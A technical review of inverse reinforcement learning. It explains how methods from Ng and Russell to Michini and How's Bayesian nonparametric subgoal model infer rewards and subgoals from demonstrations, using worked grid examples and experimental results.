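# Segmenting demonstrations into subgoals and locally consistent reward functions

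## Inverse reinforcement learning and the single-reward assumption, 1998 to 2012

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The input is a set of demonstrations, each a recorded sequence of states and the actions that a demonstrator, called the expert, took in them. Experts in published work have included helicopter pilots and taxi drivers. The output is a reward function that would make the expert's actions optimal or nearly so. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it. The usual reason for inferring a reward instead of copying the behaviour, given by Arora and Doshi (2018) in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that a small change in the environment can make a copied rule of action useless while the preferences behind it still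 hold.

Standard IRL methods assume that a single fixed reward explains each demonstration. This assumption is convenient but often doubtful. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) describes a driver who plans to take the highway to lunch but switches to another route after meeting an electronic toll that has just come into effect. A single reward could still explain this drive if the toll were treated as part of the driver's situation. The alternative is to divide the drive into parts and give each part its own simple reward, called a *local reward*.

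### A nine-cell grid

IRL researchers nearly always model the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action.

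Nine cells are enough to show how this works:

```
A B C
D E F
G H I
```

The expert can move up, down, left or right, or stay. Moves always succeed, except that a move into the outer wall leaves the expert in place. Suppose cell I gives a reward of 1 for every step spent there and the other cells give none. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ as much as one now, so with γ = 0.9, staying in I forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Cell F, one move away, is worth 9, cell E is worth 8.1, and cell A, in the far corner, is worth about 6.56. These numbers are the values V(s) of the cells under the best possible behaviour.

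The Q-value of an action is what the expert can expect after taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with the sum over next states s′.

In cell E, going right or down has a Q-value of 8.1, staying has 7.29, and going up or left has 6.56. A perfect expert in E therefore goes right or down.

Real experts slip. The usual model of an imperfect one is the Boltzmann policy (also "softmax"), in which the probability of an action grows with the exponential of its Q-value:

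P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), with the sum over all actions a′.

β (written η or c in some papers) sets how reliable the expert is. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. At β = 1, the expert in E moves right about 35% of the time, down 35%, stays put 15%, and moves up or left 7% each. At β = 5, it moves right or down 99% of the time. The likelihood of a demonstration under the reward is the product of the probabilities of its actions. Many IRL methods search for the reward that makes this likelihood large. Bayesian methods also use a prior, which describes which rewards were plausible before any data.

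### Too many rewards fit

If all nine cells have the same reward, every cell has the same value, every action has the same Q-value, and every policy is optimal, including the expert's. A constant reward is therefore consistent with any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell with observing that IRL is ill-posed in this sense, meaning that the data do not determine a unique reward.

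In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell called this difficulty degeneracy and characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture by Oh, derives their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. In every state, the expert's action must lead to next states whose average value, under the expert's own policy, is at least as high as for any other action. A constant reward always meets this condition because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred, among the rewards that meet it, one that makes the expert's actions clearly better than the alternatives. As Arora and Doshi describe it, the method uses a linear program to maximise the gap in value between the best and next-best actions, summed over all states, with a penalty for large rewards.

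The Boltzmann likelihood also discourages constant rewards. In the grid, a constant reward gives each of the five actions a probability of one fifth, while a reward that favours the expert's moves gives them a higher likelihood. This narrows the candidates but doesn't identify a single reward, because adding 1 to the reward of every cell raises all Q-values equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still list this problem among the foundational ones that machine learning shares with econometrics. Formal results on what can be recovered came well after 2012.

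### Too few rewards fit

Russell (1998) and Ng and Russell (2000) also left open whether one can find "locally consistent" rewards for specific regions of the state space when behaviour is strongly inconsistent with optimality. Nguyen and colleagues restate this question. Some reward always fits, because a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal. The interesting failure is when no reward makes the expert's behaviour better than the obvious alternatives. Two small cases show how easily this happens.

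Suppose the expert patrols the rim of the grid clockwise forever (A, B, C, F, I, H, G, D and back to A), and rewards depend only on the cell. Let r be the highest reward on any of these eight cells. An expert on a cell with reward r can stay there and collect r at every step. Circling earns at most r per step, so no reward on cells can make the patrol strictly better than staying. The two tie only if all eight cells have the same reward, and then moving back and forth along the rim is just as good.

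The argument also applies to a Boltzmann expert. Moving on can be likelier than staying in every cell only if the value V rises at each step of the lap, which is impossible because the lap ends where it began. If all eight cells give the same reward, then going forwards, going backwards and staying are equally likely, so the chance of completing one clockwise lap without pausing or reversing is at most (1/3)⁸, or 1 in 6,561.

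The case depends on the expert being able to stop. On a one-way ring with no "stay" action, the expert can only circle, so any reward fits its behavior. Otherwise, the solution is to reward moves instead of cells, giving 1 for the clockwise move out of each rim cell and 0 for the other 37 of the grid's 45 state-action pairs. Circling then earns more than any other behavior. But encoding "go round" this way takes eight separate rewards, and Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) object in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* that a single global reward for such a task needs many redundant entries.

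Suppose the expert walks D, E, F, C, B, E, H, going right the first time it is in E and down the second time. A fixed deterministic policy has only one action for E. If that action is "right", the expert repeats the loop E, F, C, B forever, and if it is "down", the expert never reaches C.

Rewarding moves does not help here, because a reward on "right in E" is the same on both visits. At most, it can make right and down equally good, so that the policy chooses between them at random. If the policy goes right with probability p, it goes down with probability at most 1 − p, so the chance of going right on the first visit and down on the second is at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds one quarter. Rawat and Rust point out that an optimal policy is generally deterministic, and that econometricians explain apparently random choices by assuming that the decision maker sees part of the state that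 the analyst does not. In the crossing, that part could be whether the expert has already been to C.

Recording in the state whether the expert has visited C fixes this case. The grid now has 18 states, nine cells before C and nine after, so "E before C" and "E after C" can have different actions. A reward of 1 for being in H after C makes the expert's walk optimal, tied with eight other routes of the same length. Memory also fixes the loop. If the state includes the last corner the expert reached, for a total of 36 states, and each corner gives a reward only when the expert arrives with the previous corner in memory, the clockwise patrol is strictly best. Adding memory in this way is called *state augmentation*, and its weakness is that someone must know beforehand what is worth remembering. Researchers later disagreed over whether it makes local rewards unnecessary.

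Local rewards can also describe the crossing. A *subgoal* is a state that has a positive reward while every other state has none. The subgoal is C for the first three moves and H for the last three, and each move is optimal for the current subgoal. The state needs no memory, but one has to infer the subgoals and where the change between them occurs.

### One reward for each demonstration

The first methods to drop the single-reward assumption let different demonstrations have different rewards, but kept the same reward throughout each one. The hidden label that records which reward is in force is called an *intention*, and in this early work each demonstration has only one.

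When demonstrations reflect several intentions, the rewards and the grouping of demonstrations are both unknown, but either could be estimated from the other. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between the two. The E step holds the rewards fixed and computes the probability that each reward produced each demonstration. The M step holds those probabilities fixed and refits each reward, weighting each demonstration by the probability that the reward produced it. No round can lower the likelihood of the data. But EM can settle on a local optimum, a solution that small changes don't improve although a better one exists elsewhere, so users often run it from several random starts.

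Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, applied EM to IRL. Their E step computes

zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ Π πⱼ(s, a) / Z,

where zᵢⱼ is the probability that demonstration i belongs to cluster j, ρⱼ is the cluster's overall share, the product runs over the state-action pairs of the demonstration, πⱼ is the Boltzmann policy for the cluster's reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The M step sets each ρⱼ to the average of the zᵢⱼ and then runs ordinary IRL once per cluster, with the zᵢⱼ as weights. For that inner step the team used gradient ascent on the Boltzmann likelihood, with a reward that is a weighted sum of features. For a new demonstration, the method averages the cluster rewards by how probable each one is and acts on the average.

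They tested it on a 5×5 grid with puddles between the start and the goal. One expert gave five demonstrations that avoided the puddles, and another gave seven that ignored them. Allowed five clusters, EM returned two distinct policies and three duplicates, and it split the ambiguous demonstrations between clusters, as one would want. The test was very small, and the researchers matched clusters to experts by hand. A second test used a simulated highway, where one person imitated four kinds of driver, including a "Student" who avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road and a "Nasty" driver who hit every car. Given a new drive by the Student, the clustering method did better than learning from that drive alone or from all the drives pooled as if one driver had made them.

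Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, gave each demonstration its own reward instead of sorting demonstrations into groups. They assumed that all the rewards come from one unknown distribution and estimated it together with the rewards, so demonstrations inform one another without having to share a reward. On randomly generated MDPs, with 50-step demonstrations from Boltzmann experts, this method lost less value than a comparable model with one common reward, which slowly got worse as the number of tasks rose. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also found the Boltzmann policy awkward to justify, and offered a second model that puts a prior on how far from optimal the expert is.

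EM needs the number of clusters in advance. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), removed that requirement with a Dirichlet process mixture, which uses a prior over clusterings that doesn't fix the number of clusters. They fit the model with a method close to Gibbs sampling.

Gibbs sampling gives every unknown an arbitrary starting value, then redraws the unknowns one at a time, each from its probability distribution given the data and the current values of all the others. After enough sweeps through all the unknowns, the draws behave like samples from the joint posterior, the distribution over all the unknowns given the data. If two demonstrations share a label in 80% of the later sweeps, the probability that they share a reward is roughly 80%. When a distribution is too hard to draw from directly, a Metropolis-Hastings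 step proposes a new value and randomly accepts or rejects it, favouring values that fit better.

Choi and Kim's sampler uses Metropolis-Hastings steps to update both the cluster assignments and the rewards. For each demonstration, it proposes either an existing cluster, with probability proportional to the number of other demonstrations in it, or a new cluster with a reward drawn from the prior. It always accepts a cluster that fits the demonstration better, and accepts one that fits worse with probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. It then proposes a new reward for each cluster by taking a noisy gradient step toward higher posterior probability.

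Their highway test had three artificial drivers and three demonstrations from each. The score was the value lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one, so lower is better:

| Method | Value lost | Clusters found (true number 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate IRL for each demonstration | 0.52 | none |
| EM, at most 3 clusters | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| EM, at most 6 clusters | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Choi and Kim, normal prior | 0.36 | 3.1 |

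EM did worst when it had the correct number of clusters, which Choi and Kim attributed to local optima. On average it did worse than no clustering, though with six clusters the error bars cover that difference. In the video game *Mario Bros*, with four playing styles and three demonstrations of each, their own method found five clusters. It grouped one of the coin collector's demonstrations with the all-round expert's and put one of the enemy killer's in a separate cluster. EM failed to match the four styles even after 100 restarts.

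Researchers continued to cluster whole demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) used EM without fixing the number of clusters in advance, and Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, gave EM a better starting point by first grouping the demonstrations by their features. This work does not address the crossing, because the two moves out of E belong to the same demonstration and so get the same reward however well the clustering works. Choi and Kim acknowledged that even a single agent's reward may change with the situation, but their model holds it fixed within each demonstration.

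### Where to attach the label

A finer label can attach to a state, a time step or a segment, and the choice decides which behaviour the model can express.

Labels on states are the closest match to the question Russell and Ng asked in 2000, which was about regions of the state space. These labels can explain the loop if the subgoal is C in cells A and B, I in cells C and F, G in cells I and H, and A in cells G and D, because each clockwise move is then the only best one. They cannot explain the crossing, because both visits to E get the same label. A positive answer to the question as worded would therefore still leave out some ordinary behaviour, such as passing through the same hallway on the way to two different rooms.

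Labels on time steps handle both cases, since the second move of the crossing can have one label and the sixth another. But they allow too much freedom. If six moves can have six unrelated labels, almost any walk can be explained. Nor can we use labels on past steps to infer anything about a cell the expert has never visited.

A segment is a run of consecutive steps with the same local reward. The crossing needs two segments and one change point. To favor long segments over constant switching, a model must link the label at each step to the label at the next. The standard tool for this is the hidden Markov model.

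A hidden Markov model has a chain of unobserved labels. Each label depends only on the one before it, through a table of switching probabilities, and each observation depends only on the current label. In IRL, the label is the intention and the observation is the expert's action, with probabilities from the Boltzmann policy for that intention's reward. Suppose there are two intentions and each persists from one step to the next with probability 0.9. Over the six moves of the crossing, a given pattern with a single switch has prior probability 0.9⁴ × 0.1, about 0.066, while a pattern that switches at every step has 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The second pattern would be more probable overall only if it made the observed actions far more likely than the first did. The standard algorithms are Viterbi, which finds the most probable sequence of labels, and Baum-Welch, the form of EM for this model,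 which estimates the switching probabilities.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) assigned a subgoal to each decision and ignored the order of the decisions. IRL methods that modeled subgoals as a chain came later.

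## Inferring subgoals with a Chinese restaurant process, 2012

Bernard Michini and Jonathan How, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called their method Bayesian nonparametric inverse reinforcement learning (BNIRL). It sorts a demonstration's state-action pairs into groups and infers one subgoal for each. "Nonparametric" means that the user doesn't have to fix the number of groups.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave two reasons for preferring several simple rewards to one complicated one. First, a complicated reward has more parameters to estimate, so the search covers a larger space. Second, testing any candidate reward requires solving the MDP for it (finding the value of every state under the best behaviour), which takes a lot of computation when there are many states. The IRL methods it compared against did this at every step of the search, and the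 number of steps needed was not known in advance.

### A subgoal for every decision

In BNIRL, the reward for a subgoal g is a positive constant c in state g and 0 elsewhere. Michini and How also defined a feature-based version, in which the reward applies to every state with the subgoal's feature values. If the only feature is whether a cell is next to a door, then all cells next to a door form one subgoal.

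An expert heading for g follows the Boltzmann policy for that reward, choosing action a in state s with probability P(a | s, g). Doubling c doubles every Q-value, so it has the same effect as doubling the reliability β (α in their paper).

The crossing walk on the nine-cell grid (D, E, F, C, B, E, H) shows how much information single decisions carry. With c = 1, γ = 0.9 and β = 5, the six moves have these probabilities under the two subgoals:

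| Move | Heading for C | Heading for H |
|---|---|---|
| Right from D | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Right from E | 0.50 | 0.0002 |
| Up from F | 0.98 | 0.0002 |
| Left from C | 0.004 | 0.48 |
| Down from B | 0.0002 | 0.97 |
| Down from E | 0.0002 | 0.99 |

Five of the six moves clearly belong to one subgoal or the other. These include the two different moves out of E, since no fixed deterministic policy could produce both. The first move is ambiguous because going right from D is a good first step towards either cell.

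### The Chinese restaurant process

BNIRL needs a prior over ways of grouping the pairs, and the prior must allow any number of groups. Michini and How used the Chinese restaurant process (CRP), which takes its name from a story about a restaurant with an unlimited supply of tables. Each customer is a state-action pair and each table is a group. The first customer sits at the first table. Customer i then chooses as follows:

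- an occupied table j, with probability nⱼ / (i − 1 + η), where nⱼ is the number of customers already there;
- a new table, with probability η / (i − 1 + η).

If η = 1 and three customers are seated, two at one table and one at another, the fourth joins the table of two with probability 1/2, joins the table of one with probability 1/4, and starts a new table with probability 1/4. Large groups therefore tend to grow, and new ones become rarer as the data accumulate. At η = 1, the expected number of groups under the prior is about 5 for 100 pairs and between 7 and 8 for 1,000. A smaller η lowers this number.

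The choice of η may matter less than it seems. In the doctoral thesis *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, Michini (2013) tested a CRP model on points drawn from five clusters in the plane. The sampler found the right number of clusters within 20 iterations, and the results were nearly identical for every η from 1 to 10,000. But clusters of points are easier to find than subgoals, since every point shows directly where its cluster lies.

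The CRP is *exchangeable*, which means that the probability of a grouping depends on the sizes of the groups and not on the order in which the customers arrived. For the six moves of the crossing, with η = 1, putting the first three moves in one group and the last three in another has prior probability 1/180, and so does putting moves 1, 3 and 5 in one group and moves 2, 4 and 6 in another. A hidden Markov model with persistent intentions would give the first pattern a much higher probability. Michini and How presented ignoring order as an advantage, because the result does not depend on where each demonstration starts and the method can handle a task that ends where it began. The drawback is that closeness in time does not help to determine which decisions belong together.

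Writing z for the assignments, g for the subgoals and g(zᵢ) for the subgoal of the group that contains pair i, the whole model is

P(a, z, g | s) = P(z) × Π P(gⱼ) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, g(zᵢ)).

P(z) is the CRP probability of the grouping. The first product multiplies the prior probabilities of the subgoals, one for each group. The second multiplies the Boltzmann probabilities of the actions, one for each pair. As Šošić and colleagues point out, this models only the actions and takes the visited states as given.

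Two of the three factors favor fewer subgoals, and the third favors a closer fit to the moves. In the crossing example, with η = 1 and all nine cells equally likely beforehand as subgoals, the prior probability of one group is 270 times that of a three-and-three split. The CRP contributes a factor of 30, and choosing a second subgoal from the nine cells contributes a factor of 9. But the six moves are about 11 million times less likely under the best single subgoal, E, than under C followed by H, so the split is about 40,000 times as probable as the single group overall. A third subgoal would have to improve the fit enough to outweigh a similar drop in prior probability, which is how BNIRL avoids giving every decision its own subgoal.

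### Sampling the assignments and the subgoals

There are far too many possible groupings to try them all, so BNIRL uses Gibbs sampling. The sampler starts with every pair in one group and draws that group's subgoal from the prior. In each sweep, it redraws every group's subgoal and then every pair's assignment. The distribution for each draw is proportional to the product of the model's factors that contain the variable being redrawn.

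For an assignment, those factors are the CRP term and the probability of one action. Because the CRP is exchangeable, the sampler can treat any pair as the last customer to arrive, which gives

P(zᵢ = j | everything else) ∝ nⱼ × P(aᵢ | sᵢ, gⱼ) for an existing group,

P(zᵢ = new | everything else) ∝ η × P(aᵢ | sᵢ, g_new) for a new one.

Here nⱼ excludes pair i, and the sampler draws g_new from the prior. The symbol ∝ means the weights must still be divided by their total. The following step uses illustrative numbers, with two existing subgoals, X and Y, and η = 1. The action probability for the new subgoal is an average over the prior.

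| Option | CRP weight | Probability of the action | Product | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal X | 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| Subgoal Y | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.75 |
| New subgoal | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

X has more than twice as many pairs as Y, but the action is twelve times as likely under Y, so the pair usually joins Y. When an action is equally likely under two subgoals, the odds depend only on the sizes of their groups, as with the first move of the crossing. If the other five moves are already in the right groups, two with C and three with H, the first move is about one and a half times as likely to join H as C. The expert was heading for C, as the next move shows, but the model cannot use that evidence.

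For a subgoal, the relevant factors are its prior probability and the probabilities of all the actions in its group:

P(gⱼ | everything else) ∝ P(gⱼ) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, gⱼ), with the product over the pairs in group j.

The conference paper mistakenly prints this equation with a sum in place of the product. The previous line of the derivation contains the joint probability of all the observations in the group, and the model treats those observations as independent given the subgoal, so their probabilities multiply. Michini justifies the same step in the thesis by noting that each observation depends only on its assigned subgoal, which also implies a product.

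Multiplying the probabilities can give very different results from adding them. For example, a group might have three pairs and two candidate subgoals, one giving each of the three actions a probability of 0.5 and the other giving them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. The product is about 15 times higher for the first candidate, because the second nearly rules out something the expert did. The sum is higher for the second, at 1.81 to 1.5. A sum also doesn't strengthen the case for the better subgoal as similar pairs accumulate. If one subgoal gives every action a probability of 0.6 and another gives 0.5, the ratio of their sums is 1.2 to 1 however many pairs there are, while the ratio of their products reaches about 80 million to 1 after 100 pairs.

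A sampler that used the sum would not draw from the model's posterior, and it would have trouble telling a true subgoal from the cells around it. BNIRL recovered the exact cells in its tests, so the mistake is probably only in the printed equation. Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019) repeated the sum in their version of the equation in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which extends BNIRL to robot tasks in which each subgoal has its own constraints.

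### Only visited states can be subgoals

Each of these draws needs Q-values for every candidate subgoal, so a grid of 400 cells would require solving 400 MDPs. Michini and How reduced the number by assuming that every subgoal is a state in which the demonstration records an action. Under this assumption, the expert may act suboptimally on the way to a subgoal but must reach it.

The candidate subgoals then form a short list that is known before sampling starts. BNIRL solves the MDP once for each state on the list and stores the results, so each sweep only looks up numbers and multiplies them. The usual IRL method can't solve its MDPs in advance because its reward has continuous weights, and each step of the search produces new ones. The number of MDPs it solves therefore depends on the length of the search, while BNIRL solves at most one for each distinct state in the demonstration. Michini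 and How expected this to help most when the state space is large and the demonstration is short. Each MDP still covers the full state space, however, and Michini's later work replaced the exact solutions with approximations.

The assumption causes a problem when the recording stops early. If the data end halfway through a driver's trip home, home is not among the candidate subgoals, and BNIRL can only choose some point along the road. The six moves in the crossing start from D, E, F, C, B and E, so H becomes a candidate only if the recording also contains an action taken in H, such as a final "stay".

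### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Michini and How proved that BNIRL converges in the sense that, if its model generated the data, the most probable of the sampled estimates minimises the expected loss as the number of iterations goes to infinity. The loss is 0 if an estimate gets every assignment and subgoal exactly right, and 1 otherwise. (The conference paper swaps these two values, and Michini corrects them.)

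The proof has three steps:

1. The expected score of an estimate is 1 minus its posterior probability, so the best estimate is the most probable one.
2. The Boltzmann policy, the CRP and the prior over candidate subgoals never give an allowed option a probability of zero. The sampler can therefore get from any configuration to any other, and this is enough for its draws to converge to the posterior.
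3. With enough draws from the posterior, the most probable answer among them converges to the most probable answer overall.

Swapping the names of two groups makes no real difference, so there are always several best answers, and the sampler only has to find one.

This guarantee gives no rate of convergence, and Michini and How leave that to the general literature on Gibbs sampling. There are about 52 trillion ways to group 20 pairs, so a run of 100 sweeps visits almost none of them. The guarantee also concerns the most probable answer, which may not be the true one. In the crossing, with the same settings as before, the answer that wrongly puts the first move with H is about one and a half times as probable as the true one, and running the sampler for longer would not correct this.

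The assumption about the data is also strong. In the model, the expert picks a subgoal at every decision without regard to the previous one, then chooses a Boltzmann action. Someone who walks to one place and then to another does not behave like this. If the expert was heading for a state it never reached, the true subgoal has zero prior probability, so no number of iterations will find it.

### Three tests on a 20 by 20 grid

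Michini and How tested BNIRL on a simulated 400-cell grid with walls. The agent could move in eight directions or stay. A move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise, according to the thesis, in an adjacent one. The discount factor was 0.99. The demonstrator always took the best action for its current reward or subgoal, so all the noise came from the movement. Michini and How counted the state-action pairs in the demonstrations for which the learned policy chose a different action from the demonstrator's, and averaged this count over 25 runs. They did not report the values of β and η for these tests.

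In the first test, the demonstrator went to (10, 12), then to (2, 17) and then to (2, 2), choosing each new subgoal only after reaching the previous one. The loss reached its minimum after roughly 40 iterations. After 100, the most probable subgoals were the three correct cells, but the assignments had still not settled for actions that fitted more than one subgoal. The model should lead us to expect this, because a subgoal is inferred from every state-action pair in its group, so a few clear decisions are enough to locate it, whereas each assignment depends on a single action and the sizes of the groups. The result is good enough for finding where the demonstrator was going, but less useful for finding when it switched subgoals, because the ambiguous moves are often near the switch.

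The second test put BNIRL at a disadvantage on paper. The demonstrator followed one fixed reward, a randomly weighted sum of six features, each of which was the distance to some reference cell, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. There were five demonstrations of 15 actions, all starting at (15, 1). Michini and How compared BNIRL, in its state and feature versions, with three methods that look for a single reward:

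- a method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which finds a reward whose policy matches the expert's average feature values;
- Maximum Margin Planning, which chooses the reward by minimising a loss between the expert's actions and the predicted ones;
- Bayesian IRL, which samples from a posterior over single rewards.

BNIRL matched the other three methods, even though the data suited them. Every method except Bayesian IRL reached the same minimum loss within 20 iterations, and Bayesian IRL needed about 100. So a few subgoals can replace a reward that varies over the whole grid, at least along the paths the expert took. The test was not hard, because all five demonstrations followed the same policy from the same starting cell and so probably covered only a small part of the grid.

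The running times come from this second test. The paper gives the first two columns below, and Michini adds the number of iterations each method needed and the total time. The last column, calculated from the first two, gives the iteration at which BNIRL starts to take less total time if both methods run for the same number of iterations.

| Method | Start-up (s) | Per iteration (s) | Iterations to converge | Total (s) | BNIRL cheaper from iteration |
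|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNIRL | 15.3 | 0.21 | 10 | 17.4 | |
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.42 | 1.65 | 10 | 16.9 | 11 |
| Maximum Margin Planning | 0.41 | 1.16 | 20 | 23.6 | 16 |
| Bayesian IRL | 0.56 | 3.27 | 105 | 344 | 5 |

BNIRL spends nearly all its time solving MDPs before the first sweep. This initial step takes about 14.9 seconds longer than that of Abbeel and Ng's method, but each iteration is 1.44 seconds faster, so the total times would be equal shortly after the tenth iteration. Both methods had converged by then, with BNIRL finishing half a second later. BNIRL was about a quarter faster than Maximum Margin Planning and 20 times faster than Bayesian IRL.

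These figures show how the computing time is distributed, but they don't rank the methods, because the code was unoptimised Matlab and, as Michini explains, the example was chosen so that BNIRL and Abbeel and Ng's method would take about the same time overall. Michini expects BNIRL to be slower when there is a lot of demonstration data and only one goal, because each additional distinct state means another MDP to solve. BNIRL should be faster when the demonstration is short and there are many subgoals.

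In the third test, the demonstrator started at (10, 1), visited (19, 9), (10, 17) and (2, 9), and returned to (10, 1). The test again used five demonstrations, but this time the features were the distances to the four subgoals. The loss of the three single-reward methods did not converge. Both versions of BNIRL did almost as well as before, and their most probable subgoals were the four true subgoals.

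This is the clearest result in the paper, but it is mainly evidence about the assumption and less about the quality of the inference. A fixed reward on cells cannot make a closed loop strictly better than standing still, so the three rival methods would have failed however long they searched. Michini and How accept that those methods could handle the loop if someone added temporal elements to the reward or divided the demonstrations by hand, but they did not run that comparison. The data also came from a demonstrator with subgoals, the kind of behaviour BNIRL looks for. Because the four legs form a ring, the route is unlikely to cross itself, so a method with one label per cell might have done nearly as well. A figure of eight, which does cross itself, would have been a better test of labels on single decisions.

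All three tests measured the loss on the same pairs that the methods had learned from, so they show how well BNIRL explains a demonstration but not how well it predicts what the expert would do elsewhere. For a new state, Michini and How proposed choosing the most probable group after summing over the possible actions. Šošić and colleagues later showed that this rule does not depend on the new state. Michini and How also suggested visiting the subgoals as waypoints in the order of the demonstration, which restores the information about time that the model had left out.

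## Subgoal inference in large and continuous spaces, 2013 to 2016

BNIRL solves an MDP over the whole state space for every candidate subgoal, so a demonstration that visits 50 cells of a million-cell grid would require solving 50 MDPs of a million states each, even though the expert never went near most of those cells. A continuous space must first be divided into cells. Michini gives the example of a quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, moving in a vertical plane. Its state has six numbers: two positions, a tilt angle, and the rate at which each changes. Covering one square metre in steps of a centimetre, with similarly modest steps for the other quantities, requires more than 10 billion states.

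*Scalable reward learning from demonstration* (Michini, Cutler and How, 2013) modifies BNIRL to avoid computing exact value functions. Michini's thesis explains two ways of doing this and adds a third method for continuous spaces.

### Solving only the relevant states

Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP) computes values only for states relevant to the demonstration. It starts with the demonstrated states and every state reachable from them in one move. The algorithm runs value iteration on this small set, repeatedly updating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. It then picks a demonstrated state at random and simulates an agent that starts there and always takes the best action under the current values. The algorithm adds every state on the simulated path, along with its neighbours, to the set and runs value iteration again. It stops when a simulation adds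 no new states.

The set limits how accurate the values can be. If no simulation enters a shortcut, the values leave it out, so the expert's route can look better than it is.

Michini timed BNIRL and Abbeel and Ng's method, each with both RTDP and full value iteration, on grids of 100 to 1,000,000 cells, averaging over 30 samples. The demonstrations started and ended in random cells. RTDP was slower on small grids because the simulations take time, but beyond about 1,000 cells it was roughly ten times faster. Michini did not run full value iteration at a million cells because it would have taken weeks. Policies learned with RTDP disagreed with the demonstrator only slightly more often than policies learned with exact values.

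Most of this gain isn't specific to BNIRL, since RTDP sped up Abbeel and Ng's method as well. BNIRL's own advantage is that many processors can work on its fixed list of candidate subgoals at once. With 25 processor cores, it was clearly the fastest method. The test measured speed, though, and a walk from one random cell to another provides little evidence about whether BNIRL can still find several subgoals when it uses the approximation.

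### Comparing actions with a controller

Arora and Doshi credit both of the 2013 remedies with avoiding a division into cells, but RTDP as Michini uses it still runs on a grid. Only the other remedy, action comparison, works directly in a continuous space. It replaces the value function with a closed-loop controller, a rule that repeatedly measures the gap between a machine's current state and a target and issues a command to close it. For each candidate subgoal g, BNIRL asks what the controller would do in state s and compares that action, a_CL, with the expert's:

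P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−β ‖a − a_CL‖).

The double bars stand for the distance between the two actions, and β again sets how reliable the expert is. Suppose a pedestrian walks due east at one metre per second, the controller moves at the same speed straight towards its target, and β is 10. If the target is an exit due east, the controller's action matches the observed velocity exactly. Compared with that case, the observed velocity is about 6 times less likely if the exit is 10 degrees to one side, and more than a million times less likely if the exit is due north.

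These ratios depend on the units. Michini writes that the scale of the distance doesn't matter because the sampler normalises the probabilities, but normalising doesn't remove a scale that is inside the exponential. Measuring the same velocities in centimetres per second, without changing β, would turn the factor of 6 into a number with 76 digits. Changing the units therefore requires changing β too.

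Action comparison omits planning. Michini's controller commands a velocity straight towards the subgoal and ignores obstacles. Someone who walks round a table to reach a door seems to be heading somewhere else at first, so the sampler may add a subgoal at the corner of the table. A better controller, if one exists, would reduce this problem.

Michini tried the method on recordings of people crossing the Informatics Forum at the University of Edinburgh, an open hall where straight-line paths are a fair assumption. The data were 1,000 state-action pairs from walks that started in one corner and mostly led to one of four places. After about 400 iterations, BNIRL had found a subgoal at each of these places and a fifth subgoal that Michini attributed to noise in the velocities.

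The hardware tests took place in RAVEN, an indoor flight laboratory at MIT where cameras track the vehicles. A person held a switched-off quadrotor and moved it through the air by hand while the system recorded its position and velocity, which Michini reduced to 20 samples per second. There were three demonstrations:

| Movement by hand | Subgoals found | Flight by a real quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
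| A path with four corners | 4, one at each corner | Close match |
| Random moves between the corners of a square | 4, one at each corner | None reported |
| A flip | 2, at the bottom and, upside down, at the top | Close match |

Sampling took about three seconds for each demonstration, and going from demonstration to flight took around ten seconds in total on one computer. Michini judged the flights by plotting them over the hand movements and gave no error figure. They matched closely in large part because an existing flight controller steered the quadrotor between subgoals. Two subgoals are enough for a flip only because that controller can already turn a quadrotor upside down and back. The random moves are better evidence for BNIRL itself, since they had no fixed order and the method still found the four corners.

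### Rewards that cover a region

For machines without a suitable controller, Michini developed Gaussian process subgoal reward learning (GPSRL). A reward at a single point is useless in a continuous space because the machine will almost never be in exactly that state. GPSRL spreads the reward over a neighbourhood by using a Gaussian process, which predicts a function's value at any point from its values at known points, giving more weight to nearby ones. Here the only known point is the subgoal, with reward r. Under the kernel (the measure of nearness) that Michini used, and with no noise, the predicted reward at distance d is

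r × exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is a length scale. At a distance of ℓ, 61% of the reward remains, and at 3ℓ about 1%.

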